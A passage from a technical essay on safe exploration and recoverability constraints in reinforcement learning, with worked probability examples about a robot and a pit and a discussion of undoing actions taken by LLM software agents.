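then requires that whenever the robot follows the signs from some step on, it eventually reaches safety. In a pit without an exit, the robot could follow the sign forever and never reach safety, so the formula would be false there. The method depends on being able to choose the system's structure and outputs. A robot that explores somebody else's building finds no signposts.

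### Exploring only where return is likely

Moldovan and Abbeel made the possibility of return their definition of safety in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*. Their agent doesn't know the transition probabilities, but it has a belief, a probability distribution over the environments it might be in. It explores with an outbound policy π_o until a recall time T, which comes at random, for example when fuel runs low. It then switches to a return policy π_r. The outbound policy is δ-safe if there is a return policy such that

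P(the agent gets home after following π_o until T and then π_r) ≥ δ,

where the probability takes into account both chance and the agent's uncertainty about its environment.

Three simpler definitions fail, as their counterexamples show, and each failure has a parallel in the building:

- *Listing safe states and actions.* Suppose the pit has no ramp. Two walks through the passage leave the robot at home with probability 0.9² = 0.81, and three with probability 0.729. With δ = 0.8, the same action is acceptable twice but not three times, so safety depends on the whole policy.
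- *Requiring only that some way back exists.* Suppose two tunnels lead out of the pit. One goes home and the other is a trap, but the robot can't tell which is which. A way back certainly exists, yet the robot has only an even chance of choosing it.
- *Planning with average probabilities.* Suppose the ramp either always works or never does, with equal probability. In the averaged model, each attempt to climb succeeds half the time, so a robot that keeps trying gets out with probability 1. The true probability is 0.5.

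Moldovan and Abbeel proved that deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard in general, so no efficient general method is known. Their proof encodes 3SAT, a standard hard problem that asks whether variables can be set to true or false so that every clause in a list has at least one true alternative out of three. The route home passes through a group of three states for each clause, and the agent can move on from a state only if its alternative is true. The agent therefore has some chance of getting home exactly when all the clauses can be true together.

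Their algorithm avoids the problem by using a stricter condition that is easier to check. It plans with the average probabilities but subtracts a penalty for uncertainty at each step,

σ(s, a) = Σ E[min(0, P(s′ | s, a) − p(s′ | s, a))], summed over s′,

where P is the unknown true probability, p is its average under the belief, and E averages over the belief. For the ramp that always or never works, success and failure each contribute −1/4, so σ = −1/2. The resulting lower bound v on the probability of getting out satisfies v = 1/2 + v/2 − 1/2, which gives v = 0. The true value is 1/2, and half the penalty would give exactly this. Moldovan and Abbeel also found that the penalty in their grid worlds was twice as large as it needed to be. The algorithm never accepts a policy that breaks the condition under its belief, but it may reject a safe one.

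In the grid worlds, each square had a random height from 1 to 5. The agent could drop any distance but climb only one level at a time, and it saw the heights only of neighbouring squares. A standard explorer that favoured unseen squares got stuck in low places. On randomly generated maps, the safe explorer uncovered a larger share of the squares, even though it had fewer moves to choose from.

The researchers then simulated a rover for 15,000 steps on a map of a two-square-kilometre area of Mars. They measured how much the rover reduced its uncertainty about the terrain, using the entropy of its height model:

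| Required probability of return | Reduction in entropy |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| No requirement | 3,214 |

The unconstrained rover learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. Among the constrained rovers, those allowed a greater risk of not getting home could explore more. No policy could meet a requirement that the rover get home with probability 1.0.

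This definition of safety requires only that the agent be able to return, so the agent may pass through harmful states on its way. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause added a separate safety condition four years later in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*. Their agent knows where each action leads but not which states are safe, and it assumes that nearby states have similar safety values. It visits a new state only if it can classify the state as safe with high confidence, reach it from states already classified as safe, and return to them through safe states. The paper proves that, with high probability, the agent never enters an unsafe state and eventually explores everything it can safely reach, up to a chosen accuracy.

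They also tested the method on Mars terrain, where it explored over 80% of the safely reachable area. Without the return condition, the rover quickly got stuck. When only the safety condition was removed, it drove across the edge of a crater and eventually attempted an unsafe action. The experiments used narrower confidence intervals than the proof requires, so the theoretical guarantee doesn't cover them.

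The crater also shows how a constraint can create a trap. The rover's model treated Mars as flat, with every state reachable from every other, so the modeled environment was communicating. But the only ways out of the crater were slopes that the safety condition forbade, so a rover that satisfied the condition could not leave, even if one that violated it might.

Zhang and Guo combined the return requirement with LTL tasks. They point out that a planner can't just add the return to the task, because the two conflict. For example, the task FG workshop requires the robot to settle in the workshop forever. Adding GF home makes the task impossible, even though a robot in the workshop may be able to go home at every step. Their planner therefore computes two policies, one that satisfies the task with at least a given probability and another that could bring the robot home if necessary. AG EF home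 says that the robot can always get home, which LTL can't express. The return policy provides this ability, but only with a chosen probability. Like Moldovan and Abbeel, they replace the hard condition with a stricter one that uses the same penalty. The robot updates its model as it moves.

Later research has broadened the idea of return. Shields can compute sets of states from which recovery is still possible, and Taheri and Aksaray's robot avoids commit states, which rule out some ways of completing its task. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) cites two other approaches as forerunners of its work on software agents. One trains a reset policy to keep an agent out of states that it can't reliably leave. The other penalises an agent for reducing the set of states it can still reach.

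### Undoing the actions of software agents

Agents based on large language models edit files, change databases, send messages and make payments. *POLAR* (2026) restates the definition from classical planning, in which an action is reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the state before it. Software can often do this by rollback, which restores a saved copy. When it can't, a compensating action may offset the effect, as a refund offsets a payment. According to *Revisable by Design* (2026), cutting back an agent's context always restores what the agent knew earlier, but the agent's effects on the outside world may remain.

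According to Waghmare and Sufi, exact restoration has three requirements. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the agent must be able to write it back without help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the changed state. The third requirement rules out undoing a disclosure. If an agent posts a password in public and then deletes the message, anyone who read it still knows the password.

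Recovery therefore depends partly on the choice of labels. If "safe" means that no password is visible, deleting the message ends the failure, and the agent can still satisfy GF safe. If it means that no outsider knows the password, the failure may last forever.

Even restoring a file can do damage. In Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, restoring a saved copy erased edits that someone else had made in the meantime. Merging the two versions kept those edits if they were in a separate paragraph, but overlapping edits had to wait for a decision.

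Their registry of 536 tools for such agents puts 115 in the least reversible of five classes, but these labels are drafts. One of the researchers reviewed 150 tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed. Only 75 of his 148 ratings matched the registry, and 67 were more severe. So it can be hard to tell whether a tool's effects are reversible, even with the documentation.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated company that had to get a repository address from a colleague, Alex Turner. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and spent its last 81 turns waiting for a reply. Restoring the agent's own state would have removed its mistaken belief that it had asked the right person, but the account would still have had the wrong name.

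Wang and colleagues also analysed 95 failed runs of other agent systems, using a language model to annotate them. They judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or a stopping rule, so the agent would have repeated the error after a rollback. None of these runs had effects on outside systems, so the figures don't measure how often such effects would make rollback fail.

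Rollback can cause new failures. An agent restored to a point before a payment may have no record of it and pay again. Lost confirmations can cause a similar problem. Wang and colleagues cite UndoBench, a benchmark in which agents that simply retried after losing a confirmation duplicated outside effects in 53% of trials. In another benchmark, LIMBO, attaching a unique key to each request, so that the receiving service could recognise repeats, cut duplicates from 28% to 4%. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of the 435 works it examined.

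In a small model from Wang and colleagues, a clean run picks up an error with probability 0.03 at each step. A run with an error becomes clean again with probability r and fails irreversibly with probability 0.05. Raising r from 0 to 0.25 raises the chance of surviving 100 steps from about 0.1 to about 0.6. But even with r at 0.25, the chance of surviving 1,000 steps is only about 0.01, and it keeps falling towards zero over longer runs. Irreversible failure is the model's only end component as long as some errors lead to it, so the run violates GF safe with probability 1 however likely recovery is.

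A designer can change the long-run result only by stopping errors from becoming irreversible. The recent system Cordon holds an agent's outgoing effects in an outbox and checks them together before releasing them. The agent can still discard a wrong payment while it is in the outbox.

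## What each constraint lets an agent attempt: a worked comparison

A robot at the mouth of the passage doesn't know whether a fall into the pit would be irreversible. Suppose it assigns probability 0.8 to the pit having an exit. Each crossing brings the robot home with probability 0.9 and ends in the pit with probability 0.1. If there is an exit, each step of searching gets the robot out with probability 0.5; otherwise it never gets out. The robot plans to make a set number of crossings and then stay home. A crossing that ends in a fall counts toward that number, and after climbing out the robot makes any crossings that remain.

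These numbers are enough to compare what the robot may attempt under G safe, bounded recovery with a three-step deadline, FG safe, and GF safe.

### One crossing, ten crossings, endless crossings

With a single crossing, the robot satisfies G safe if it doesn't fall, which has probability 0.9. It violates FG safe and GF safe only if it falls and there is no exit, because a robot that keeps searching for an exit that exists finds it with probability 1. Both constraints therefore hold with probability

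1 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.98.

The robot violates bounded recovery if it falls and three searches in a row fail. That is certain without an exit and has probability 1/8 with one, so the constraint holds with probability

1 − 0.1 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 1/8) = 0.97.

For ten crossings it is tempting to calculate 0.98¹⁰, which is about 0.82. This would be correct if every fall led into a new pit. But the robot always falls into the same pit, which either has an exit every time or never has one. We therefore have to work out the two cases separately and weight them by 0.8 and 0.2:

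| Ten crossings, then home | With an exit | Without an exit | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| G safe | 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Recovery within 3 steps | 0.9875¹⁰ ≈ 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.78 |
| FG safe | 1 | 0.35 | 0.87 |
| GF safe | 1 | 0.35 | 0.87 |

The probability that a single crossing doesn't lead to a missed deadline is 1 − 0.1 × 1/8 = 0.9875. If there is no exit, the robot can satisfy each constraint only by never falling.

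If the robot never stops crossing, it eventually falls with probability 1. Without an exit, it then violates all four constraints. With an exit, it falls infinitely often but always gets out, so it satisfies GF safe, violates G safe and FG safe, and eventually misses a deadline.

| Plan | G safe | Recovery within 3 steps | FG safe | GF safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay home | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One crossing | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
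| Ten crossings | 0.35 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Endless crossings | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |

The 0.8 in the last row measures the robot's uncertainty about the building. Kazemi and colleagues point out that an absolutely live formula holds with probability 0 or 1 in a communicating environment. The endless plan satisfies GF safe with probability 1 in the building with an exit, which is communicating, and with probability 0 in the building without one.

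### What a threshold permits

| Plan | Passes 0.95 | Passes 0.975 | Passes 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay home | all four | all four | all four |
| One crossing | recovery within 3 steps, FG safe, GF safe | FG safe, GF safe | none |
| Ten crossings | none | none | none |
| Endless crossings | none | none | none |

For n crossings, FG safe and GF safe each hold with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9ⁿ, which is 0.962 for two crossings and 0.946 for three. At a threshold of 0.95, the robot may therefore cross twice under FG safe or GF safe, once under bounded recovery (two crossings give 0.942) and not at all under G safe. FG safe and GF safe allow only two crossings because getting trapped in a pit without an exit still violates them.

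The robot can do better with a plan that depends on whether it falls. It crosses once and must then stay home if it gets through without falling. If it falls and climbs out, it knows that there is an exit and may keep crossing. Under GF safe it can then cross forever, and the satisfaction probability of the whole plan is still 0.98. Under FG safe it can make any fixed number of further crossings without lowering the satisfaction probability, as long as it eventually stops. Under bounded recovery, each further crossing carries a risk of 0.0125, and a threshold of 0.95 allows 26 of them.

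*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* includes a decision with the same odds as the robot's pit. In one of its grid worlds, a move east is safe with probability 0.8, because only one of the five possible heights of an unseen square would block the way back. When Moldovan and Abbeel required a return with probability 1.0, their explorer did not go east, although there was much more to discover there. It did go east when they lowered the required probability.

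A threshold applies to a policy as a whole, so the robot can meet a threshold of 0.99 by tossing a coin and crossing only on heads, since 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.98 = 0.99. If the coin lands heads, the crossing is still as dangerous as before. It also matters when the robot does the calculation. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues define the threshold for a policy *from a given state*. Suppose the robot checks the threshold of 0.975 again each time it is back home, and considers only the next crossing. The probability it calculates is always at least 0.98, so it never stops crossing. Its probability of satisfying GF safe over its whole lifetime is then 0.8, and its probability of satisfying FG safe is 0. To respect the original threshold, the robot has to count the crossings it has already made.

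### Only a fall reveals the exit

Successful crossings tell the robot nothing about the pit. After a hundred of them, the probability that there is no exit is still 0.2, because a hundred successes are equally likely in either building. Failed climbs do provide evidence. By Bayes' rule, after n failed climbs,

P(no exit) = 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5ⁿ).

| Failed climbs | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
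| P(no exit) | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.996 |

Failed climbs never raise the probability that the robot is trapped to 1, but one successful climb reduces it to 0. After three failed climbs, the robot has missed its deadline and violated bounded recovery, but it still has a one in three chance of getting out. Under GF safe or FG safe, it therefore still has reason to keep searching.

The robot can therefore learn about the danger only by exposing itself to it. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies this problem in a simple model. In each round the agent sees a situation and either abstains, for a reward of 0, or acts, for a reward that is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. Abstaining doesn't reveal what acting would have earned. Liaw and Plaut prove that an agent that always acts in the first round can have an infinite expected loss, so caution is necessary.

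Caution also has provable limits. Suppose every situation is very unfamiliar, and acting is either always good or always disastrous, with equal probability. Over T rounds, an agent that never acts loses T/2 on average compared with the best choice. An agent that acts even once risks a disaster whose expected loss also grows in proportion to T. No algorithm can avoid both losses, because the agent cannot tell the two possibilities apart until it acts.

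This result depends on the agent having no indirect evidence. Moldovan and Abbeel's explorer could see neighbouring squares. In one case it rejected a move because it knew of no way back, then accepted the same move after seeing more of the map. The rover in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* inferred the safety of new ground from nearby ground, but left some safe places near a crater unexplored because it had too little data to classify them. A robot with a lamp could look into the pit from the edge, and one with a mentor could ask. Without such evidence, the robot has to decide on the basis of its 0.8.

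### An argument for exploring

A designer might still argue that a tolerant constraint makes exploration safe:

1. The formula survives the failure.
2. The environment allows return.
3. The agent will in fact return.
4. The label captures all the harm.
5. So exploration under this constraint is safe.

Kazemi and colleagues explicitly assume an absolutely live formula and a communicating environment. For GF safe, these assumptions satisfy the first two premises. They prove that their learning method then converges to a policy that satisfies the formula with the highest possible probability, but they don't claim that the agent does no harm while it learns.

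### "The formula survives the failure"

Under FG safe and GF safe, a violation is recoverable by definition, because a lasting return to safety can still satisfy the formula. Putting F in front of G safe gives the formula this property, but it doesn't make it any easier for the agent to climb out of a pit.

The threshold does give the formula some force. At 0.975, GF safe forbids the robot a second crossing after a successful first one, even though no number of falls could prove a violation. But this restriction is only as reliable as the robot's estimate of the probability that there is an exit. If the robot put that probability at 0.99 instead of 0.8, it could keep crossing forever and still satisfy GF safe at a threshold of 0.99. If there were no exit, it would end up in the pit permanently.

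### "The environment allows return"

This premise does most of the work, and the robot can't check it without falling in.

However, return doesn't have to be certain, and the designer can often make it more likely. Suppose a rope hung in the pit beforehand raises the probability of an exit from 0.8 to 0.99. Ten crossings then satisfy FG safe and GF safe with probability 1 − 0.01 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰), or about 0.993, which passes all three thresholds. The probability for G safe is still 0.35. In this example, the rope makes far more difference than the choice between FG safe and GF safe.

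For a software agent, a mechanism for undoing actions plays the role of the rope, and it too has to be in place before the agent acts. The survey *Always-On Agents* distinguishes reverting a stored fact, compensating for a half-finished task and undoing an effect on the outside world, such as a payment. Undoing outside effects matters most and is the rarest. It also requires the agent to record, as it acts, which decisions and effects depended on which information. Most of the surveyed systems don't keep this record.

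### "The agent will in fact return"

An agent that can leave the pit may have a reason to stay, as in this example adapted from Kazemi and colleagues. Suppose the pit has a reliable exit and contains ore worth one unit of reward per step, while the home room offers none. The robot must satisfy GF safe first and maximise its average reward second. If it repeatedly spends k steps in the pit and two steps going home and back, its average reward is k/(k + 2), or 0.99 when k = 198. Longer stays always increase the average, which reaches 1 only if the stays grow without limit, and GF safe allows this.

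LTL can rule this out by setting a particular deadline, but it can't require only that *some* deadline exists. *Promptness and Bounded Fairness in Concurrent and Parameterized Systems* (2019) describes an extension, Prompt-LTL, whose "prompt eventually" operator expresses this requirement. The operator would not help the robot that crosses forever, because that robot eventually misses any deadline.

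The best reply is to test whether the agent returns after a violation. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) describes an agent whose duty is to reach a checkpoint. If it slips towards a playground instead, it acquires a second duty, to get back to the start with probability at least 0.6. The researchers forced the agent to make the wrong move and verified that the second duty held from there. A designer with a simulator could run the same test by putting the robot in the pit.

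Such tests need a time limit. *SafeManip* (2026), a benchmark for robots that handle objects, adds a timeout to every "eventually" because a tester could otherwise find a violation only at the last frame of a recording, when no time is left to observe a recovery. A robot that passes has returned within the timeout, which is more than GF safe requires.

FG safe also requires the agent to stop falling. Some agents stop exploring without a rule that requires it. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, an agent can take a reward of 1/2 at every step or try an action that may start to give a reward of 1 at some unknown time, or may never do so. At the first step, trying the action once is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that the action will never give a reward rises to 102/103, and another attempt is worth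 less than 0.46. An agent that calculates in this way stops experimenting. A robot that learned less and less from its crossings might stop for the same reason, though this depends on its prior beliefs and on what it gains from crossing.

### "The label captures all the harm"

Suppose a hundred vases stand at the bottom of the pit, and every fall breaks one. When the robot climbs out, "safe" is true again and the robot can still satisfy FG safe and GF safe, even though the vase is still broken. It can also still satisfy both formulas if it lands on a person and then climbs out.

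In software the damage can be harder to see. Restoring a file erased other people's edits, and Waghmare and Sufi found that deleting a database table the agent had created could similarly erase a row somebody had since added, even though the database then looked exactly as it had at the start. They also warn that even if the agent can later compensate for an action's effects, the action may harm people first.

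If "safe" instead means that the robot is out of the pit and no vase is broken, the first fall makes it false forever, and every constraint in the comparison becomes as strict as G safe. The robot then satisfies each constraint with probability 0.9 if it crosses once, 0.35 if it crosses ten times and 0 if it keeps crossing forever. The tolerant constraints gave the robot more freedom only because the original label left out the vases.

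A designer may also fail to think of the vases. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because this lets it work faster. The designer can penalise that, but the robot might also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and listing everything it could disrupt may not be feasible.

One alternative to a list is to penalise the agent whenever it can no longer return to an earlier state. According to *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), this test gives the same penalty for one broken vase as for a hundred. The corrected label has the same defect, because breaking the first vase violates the constraint whatever happens to the other 99. The paper proposes measuring how much harder other states have become to reach, compared with a baseline, so that greater damage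 brings a larger penalty.

A similar problem arises in law when someone compensates for breaking a rule. *Thou Shalt is not You Will* (Governatori, 2014) discusses a fictional privacy law that forbids collecting personal data without a court order but excuses a collector who destroys the data before reading it. Governatori regards collecting and then destroying the data as legal but less ideal than never collecting it. To express the law in temporal logic, he defines an operator that is true if the rule always holds, or if someone breaks it and the compensation follows, so both outcomes get the same value. The operator would also be true of a robot that broke a hundred vases and replaced one.

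Robust LTL would rank a robot that never falls above one that falls and recovers, but it doesn't count the falls, and the count is what matters if each fall injures somebody. One crossing leads to 0.1 falls on average. Ten crossings lead to one fall on average if there is an exit and 0.65 if there isn't, because without an exit the robot can fall only once. The overall average for ten crossings is 0.93 falls. The satisfaction probability of 0.87 for FG safe doesn't show this average, so a designer who cares about it has to limit the expected number of falls separately.

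## What trial and error can guarantee

The comparison in the previous section assumed a 10% chance of falling on each crossing and an 80% chance that the pit has an exit. A robot that learns by trial and error has to estimate such probabilities from its own attempts, and its estimates will always be slightly wrong. A slight error hardly matters for some constraints, but for others it can turn the best policy into the worst one. In this section the robot can return to its initial state at any time, so only its final policy has to satisfy the constraint.

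### Probably approximately correct

The usual standard for a learning algorithm is that its result should be probably approximately correct (PAC). The designer picks two small numbers, ε and δ. After N steps of experience the algorithm must output a policy π such that

P( P(π ⊨ φ) ≥ p\* − ε ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where p\* is the highest satisfaction probability that any policy can achieve. The inner probability concerns what happens when the robot follows π, and the outer one concerns its luck during training. N may grow only polynomially in 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions. It may not depend on the transition probabilities, because the robot doesn't know them and has to know when to stop.

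The guarantee compares the policy with the best one available, which may be dangerous too. If every policy falls into the pit with probability at least 0.4, a policy that falls with probability 0.45 can still satisfy the guarantee with ε = 0.05.

PAC algorithms exist for ordinary discounted rewards. For LTL, Yang and colleagues proved that a formula is PAC-learnable in every environment exactly when it is finitary (decided within a fixed number of steps). "Safe for the first 100 steps" is finitary, but G safe, FG safe and GF safe are not. Proving that finitary formulas are PAC-learnable is fairly easy, because they can be turned into a reward collected over a fixed number of steps, and a PAC algorithm for that problem already existed. Proving that no other formula is PAC-learnable in every environment requires a counterexample.

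### Two buildings with the buttons swapped

The counterexample is a pair of environments, which we can picture as two buildings. In each, a robot starts in a room with two buttons and must press one of them at every step. Usually nothing happens. In the first building, button 1 has probability p of opening a door to a workshop, where the robot stays safe forever, and button 2 has probability p of opening a trapdoor to a pit with no exit. In the second building, the buttons are swapped.

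In each building, the best policy presses the button that opens the door and reaches the workshop with probability 1. But for any policy, the probabilities of reaching the workshop in the two buildings add to 1, because the button that opens the door in one building opens the trapdoor in the other. A policy that succeeds with probability 0.95 in the first building succeeds with probability 0.05 in the second. So no policy is within ε of the best in both buildings if ε is less than one half.

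Now let p be one in a million and give the robot 10,000 presses. The probability that it sees anything happen at all is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00995,

or about 1%. In the other 99% of cases it has watched 10,000 presses do nothing, which is equally likely in both buildings, so it can only guess. In at least one of the buildings, its chance of ending up with a good policy is no more than 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.5, or about 0.505.

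For the chance of a bad policy to be at most δ in both buildings, the number of presses must satisfy

N ≥ ln(2δ) / ln(1 − p).

| p | Minimum presses for δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16 |
| 0.001 | 1,609 |
| One in a million | about 1.6 million |
| One in a billion | about 1.6 billion |

All of these buildings have three states and two actions, so a PAC algorithm would have to use the same N for all of them. But any N is too small for some p.

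Bad exploration isn't the cause. The robot can fall into the pit and start again any number of times, and the proof even covers learners that can use a simulator to try any action in any state.

Yang and colleagues also ran existing learning algorithms on this pair, with five values of p from 0.1 down to 0.001 and up to 100,000 samples. For each p, the chance of getting a policy within 0.1 of the best eventually rose from 0 to 1. The number of samples needed for a 90% chance increased steeply as p fell. So the algorithms learn in practice, but someone who doesn't know p can't tell how many samples are enough.

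### When waiting is the mistake

A real robot could perhaps avoid pressing the buttons. But Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) independently proved in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* that no PAC algorithm exists for safety specifications, using a pair of environments in which doing nothing can be the wrong choice. In a robot version of their example, the robot can stay at home or move permanently to the workshop. One of the two floors is sound and the other gives way with probability p at each step, but the robot doesn't know which.

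Their version of the PAC standard lets the algorithm output a new policy at every step, as long as at most N of these policies are worse than ε-optimal. If N = 10,000, at least 10,001 of the first 20,001 policies must be ε-optimal. If p is below about five in a million, there is at least a 90% chance that the robot sees no floor give way during those steps, so the two buildings look identical. The same 20,001 policies would then have to include at least 10,001 that are ε-optimal for the first building and at least 10,001 that are ε-optimal for the second. This is impossible because no policy is ε-optimal for both, so the algorithm would need at least 20,002 policies.

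Discounted rewards avoid this problem because they give little weight to the distant future. Suppose the robot receives a reward of 1 for each safe step and the discount factor is 0.99. Staying on the sound floor forever has a value of 100. If the other floor gives way with probability one in a million per step, staying there has a value of 99.99. But the probability of satisfying G safe is 1 on the sound floor and 0 on the other. Alur and colleagues call a specification robust if a small enough error in the transition probabilities can reduce performance only a little. Discounted rewards are robust in this sense, but safety specifications are not.

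### Tolerating failures is not enough

In the building with the buttons, constraints that can still be satisfied after a failure are exactly as hard to learn as G safe. The starting room and the workshop are labelled "safe" and the pit "unsafe". With probability 1, the robot ends up either in the workshop, where it satisfies G safe, FG safe and GF safe, or in the pit, where it violates all three. The three constraints have the same satisfaction probability under every policy, so learning each one takes the same number of samples. The same is true of bounded recovery, whatever its deadline.

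The general proof uses a similar situation, which exists for every formula that isn't finitary. The agent can repeat some loop any finite number of times, and the formula can still be either satisfied or violated afterwards. For GF safe, the loop is a single safe step. Repeating it forever satisfies the formula, but an endless series of failures after any finite number of repetitions violates it. The proof places the buttons inside this loop.

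No absolutely live constraint except the trivial one is PAC-learnable in every environment. This also follows from the definition of absolutely live constraints, because every finitary formula is a safety property and the only absolutely live safety property is the trivial one.

It matters, though, that the guarantee must hold in every environment. If the pit under the two floors has a reliable ramp, and the robot can move safely between the rooms as often as it likes, it can stay in one room until the floor gives way, then climb out and settle in the other. This policy satisfies FG safe and GF safe with probability 1 in both buildings, without any training. Under G safe, the first fall is already a violation, and no policy is close to optimal in both buildings. Tolerating violations therefore helps a learner if the designer can guarantee a way back, but the PAC theorem also covers environments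 that have none.

### Learning with no known finishing time

A weaker standard is convergence in the limit. The algorithm keeps producing policies, and with probability 1 their satisfaction probabilities approach the best possible value, but no bound on how long this takes is required. Alur and colleagues left open whether any algorithm could do this for all LTL formulas. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation* (2024) proves that one can.

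The method replaces the formula with an average reward that depends on a finite memory as well as the current transition. The memory stores the state of the formula's automaton and every transition the agent has seen so far. The current transition alone wouldn't be enough. For example, if a car must visit a petrol station exactly once, a car that never goes there and a car that has already been there can drive round the same loop forever and earn the same average. The agent earns 1 per step while it appears, from the stored transitions, to have settled in an accepting end component, and 0 otherwise. If the component has an exit that the agent hasn't yet seen, the agent will eventually take it with probability 1, and adding that transition to the memory corrects the mistake.

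To maximise the average, the algorithm solves a series of discounted problems. In round k it uses the discount factor 1 − 1/k, looks for a policy within 1/k of the best and allows a failure probability of 1/k². Over infinitely many rounds these probabilities add up to π²/6, or about 1.64, so the expected number of failed rounds is below two. From some round on, every policy the algorithm finds is exactly optimal.

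The robot can't tell when it has reached that round. After 10,000 presses with no effect, it is still guessing. The proof also assumes finitely many, fully observable states, and the memory can be exponentially large.

### Assumptions that restore a guarantee

A finite horizon works because it lets the robot ignore rare events. If the robot only has to be safe for its first 100 steps and p is one in a million, even the worst policy fails with probability about 0.0001, so any policy is good enough for ε = 0.05. With a horizon of a million steps, always pressing the wrong button fails with probability 0.63, so the robot has to find out which button is which. However, a finite-horizon constraint doesn't cover what happens after the horizon, so a robot that must be safe for 100 steps may jump into the pit on the next one.

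If the requirement has to cover the whole future, the designer can supply a lower bound p_min on the probability of every possible transition. If an event never happens over many trials, that is then evidence that it can't happen. If a button can open the trapdoor, the chance that the trapdoor stays shut through n presses is at most (1 − p_min)ⁿ. Bringing this bound below 1% takes 459 presses if p_min is 0.01, and about 4.6 million if p_min is one in a million.

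The guarantee holds only if the bound is correct. If the designer assumes a bound of 0.01 and the true probability is one in a million, the robot will almost certainly conclude that the trapdoor does not exist. Such a bound is hard to justify for rare faults in a physical robot.

Knowing the transition graph, meaning which transitions are possible but not how likely they are, solves the button problem immediately because the graph shows which button opens the trapdoor. But the graph isn't always enough. Suppose each button can open both the door and the trapdoor. One opens the door with probability 3p and the trapdoor with probability p, and the other has these probabilities reversed. The best policy now reaches the workshop with probability 0.75 and the worst with probability 0.25. Swapping the buttons leaves the graph unchanged, so the robot again needs a number of presses that grows as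 p shrinks. A 2014 algorithm by Fu and Topcu uses the graph, and Yang and colleagues point out that the algorithm's guarantee also depends on how long the environment takes to settle into a steady state.

Some algorithms return whatever guarantee they can. A 2019 algorithm by Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger runs for a fixed time, then reports a policy and its ε. In the worst case ε is 1, which provides no guarantee.

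### A PAC algorithm and its falls

*A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) lets N depend on one more number, the ε-recurrence time T, which measures how quickly a run shows its long-run behaviour. Under any policy that depends only on the current product state, a run of T steps must, with probability at least 1 − ε, visit at least twice every state of some set that it will never leave. In the buttons example, with p at one in a million and ε = 0.05, T is about three million steps.

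The algorithm, ω-PAC, works in the product MDP. It treats an action in a given state as known once it has tried it k times, and until then it assumes that the action leads straight to success. It computes the best policy under these optimistic assumptions, follows it for T steps from the initial state, updates its model and repeats. It stops when its policy can reach only known actions within T steps. With probability at least 1 − δ, the final policy is within 6ε of the best. The required number of tries is

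k = ln(2|S||A|/δ) · (|S|T)² / (2ε²), rounded up,

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of product states and actions.

These numbers become large even for tiny problems. In one test, an agent in a small grid had to keep visiting two cells while avoiding a trap. The product had 12 states and 4 actions, and with T = 19, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the formula gives k ≈ 71 million for a policy that may still be 0.3 below the best. The program took about 40 minutes, and every policy it returned was optimal, so k was probably much larger than necessary. If the designer knew only p_min, the smallest transition probability (0.2 in this grid), the general bound that Perez and colleagues derive from it would put T at up to 22 billion steps instead of 19.

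The algorithm doesn't limit failures while it learns. It treats untested actions as if they will succeed, so it doesn't avoid the dangerous ones. In the grid, an action can move the agent into the trap with probability 0.4. If the algorithm has to try such an action all 71 million times, the agent gets stuck about 29 million times and stays stuck each time until the 19-step trial ends.

A second guarantee covers the training period. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the algorithm uses a policy more than 9ε below the best for only a limited number of steps, about 13 trillion for the grid. A step counts toward this limit if its policy was that poor, whether or not the agent fell, so falls under better policies aren't counted.

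### Regret is not a count of failures

Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani (2025), in *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Specifications*, measure performance during learning more directly. If the agent uses policy πₖ in episode k, its regret after K episodes is

R(K) = Σ (p\* − P(πₖ ⊨ φ)), summed over k = 1, …, K.

Given p_min, their algorithm keeps regret over K episodes to roughly the order of √K with high probability. A hundred times as many episodes therefore raises the bound about tenfold, and the average regret per episode tends to zero.

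The algorithm first handles tasks of the form "reach the goal and avoid the bad states". Before each episode, it finds the transition probabilities consistent with its data and picks the most favourable ones. The agent then follows the best policy for those probabilities until it reaches the goal or a deadline, which ends the episode. If it enters a bad state, it returns to the start and tries again within the same episode. Other LTL formulas reduce to this case once the agent knows the graph. Accepting end components become the goal, and the other end components become the bad states.

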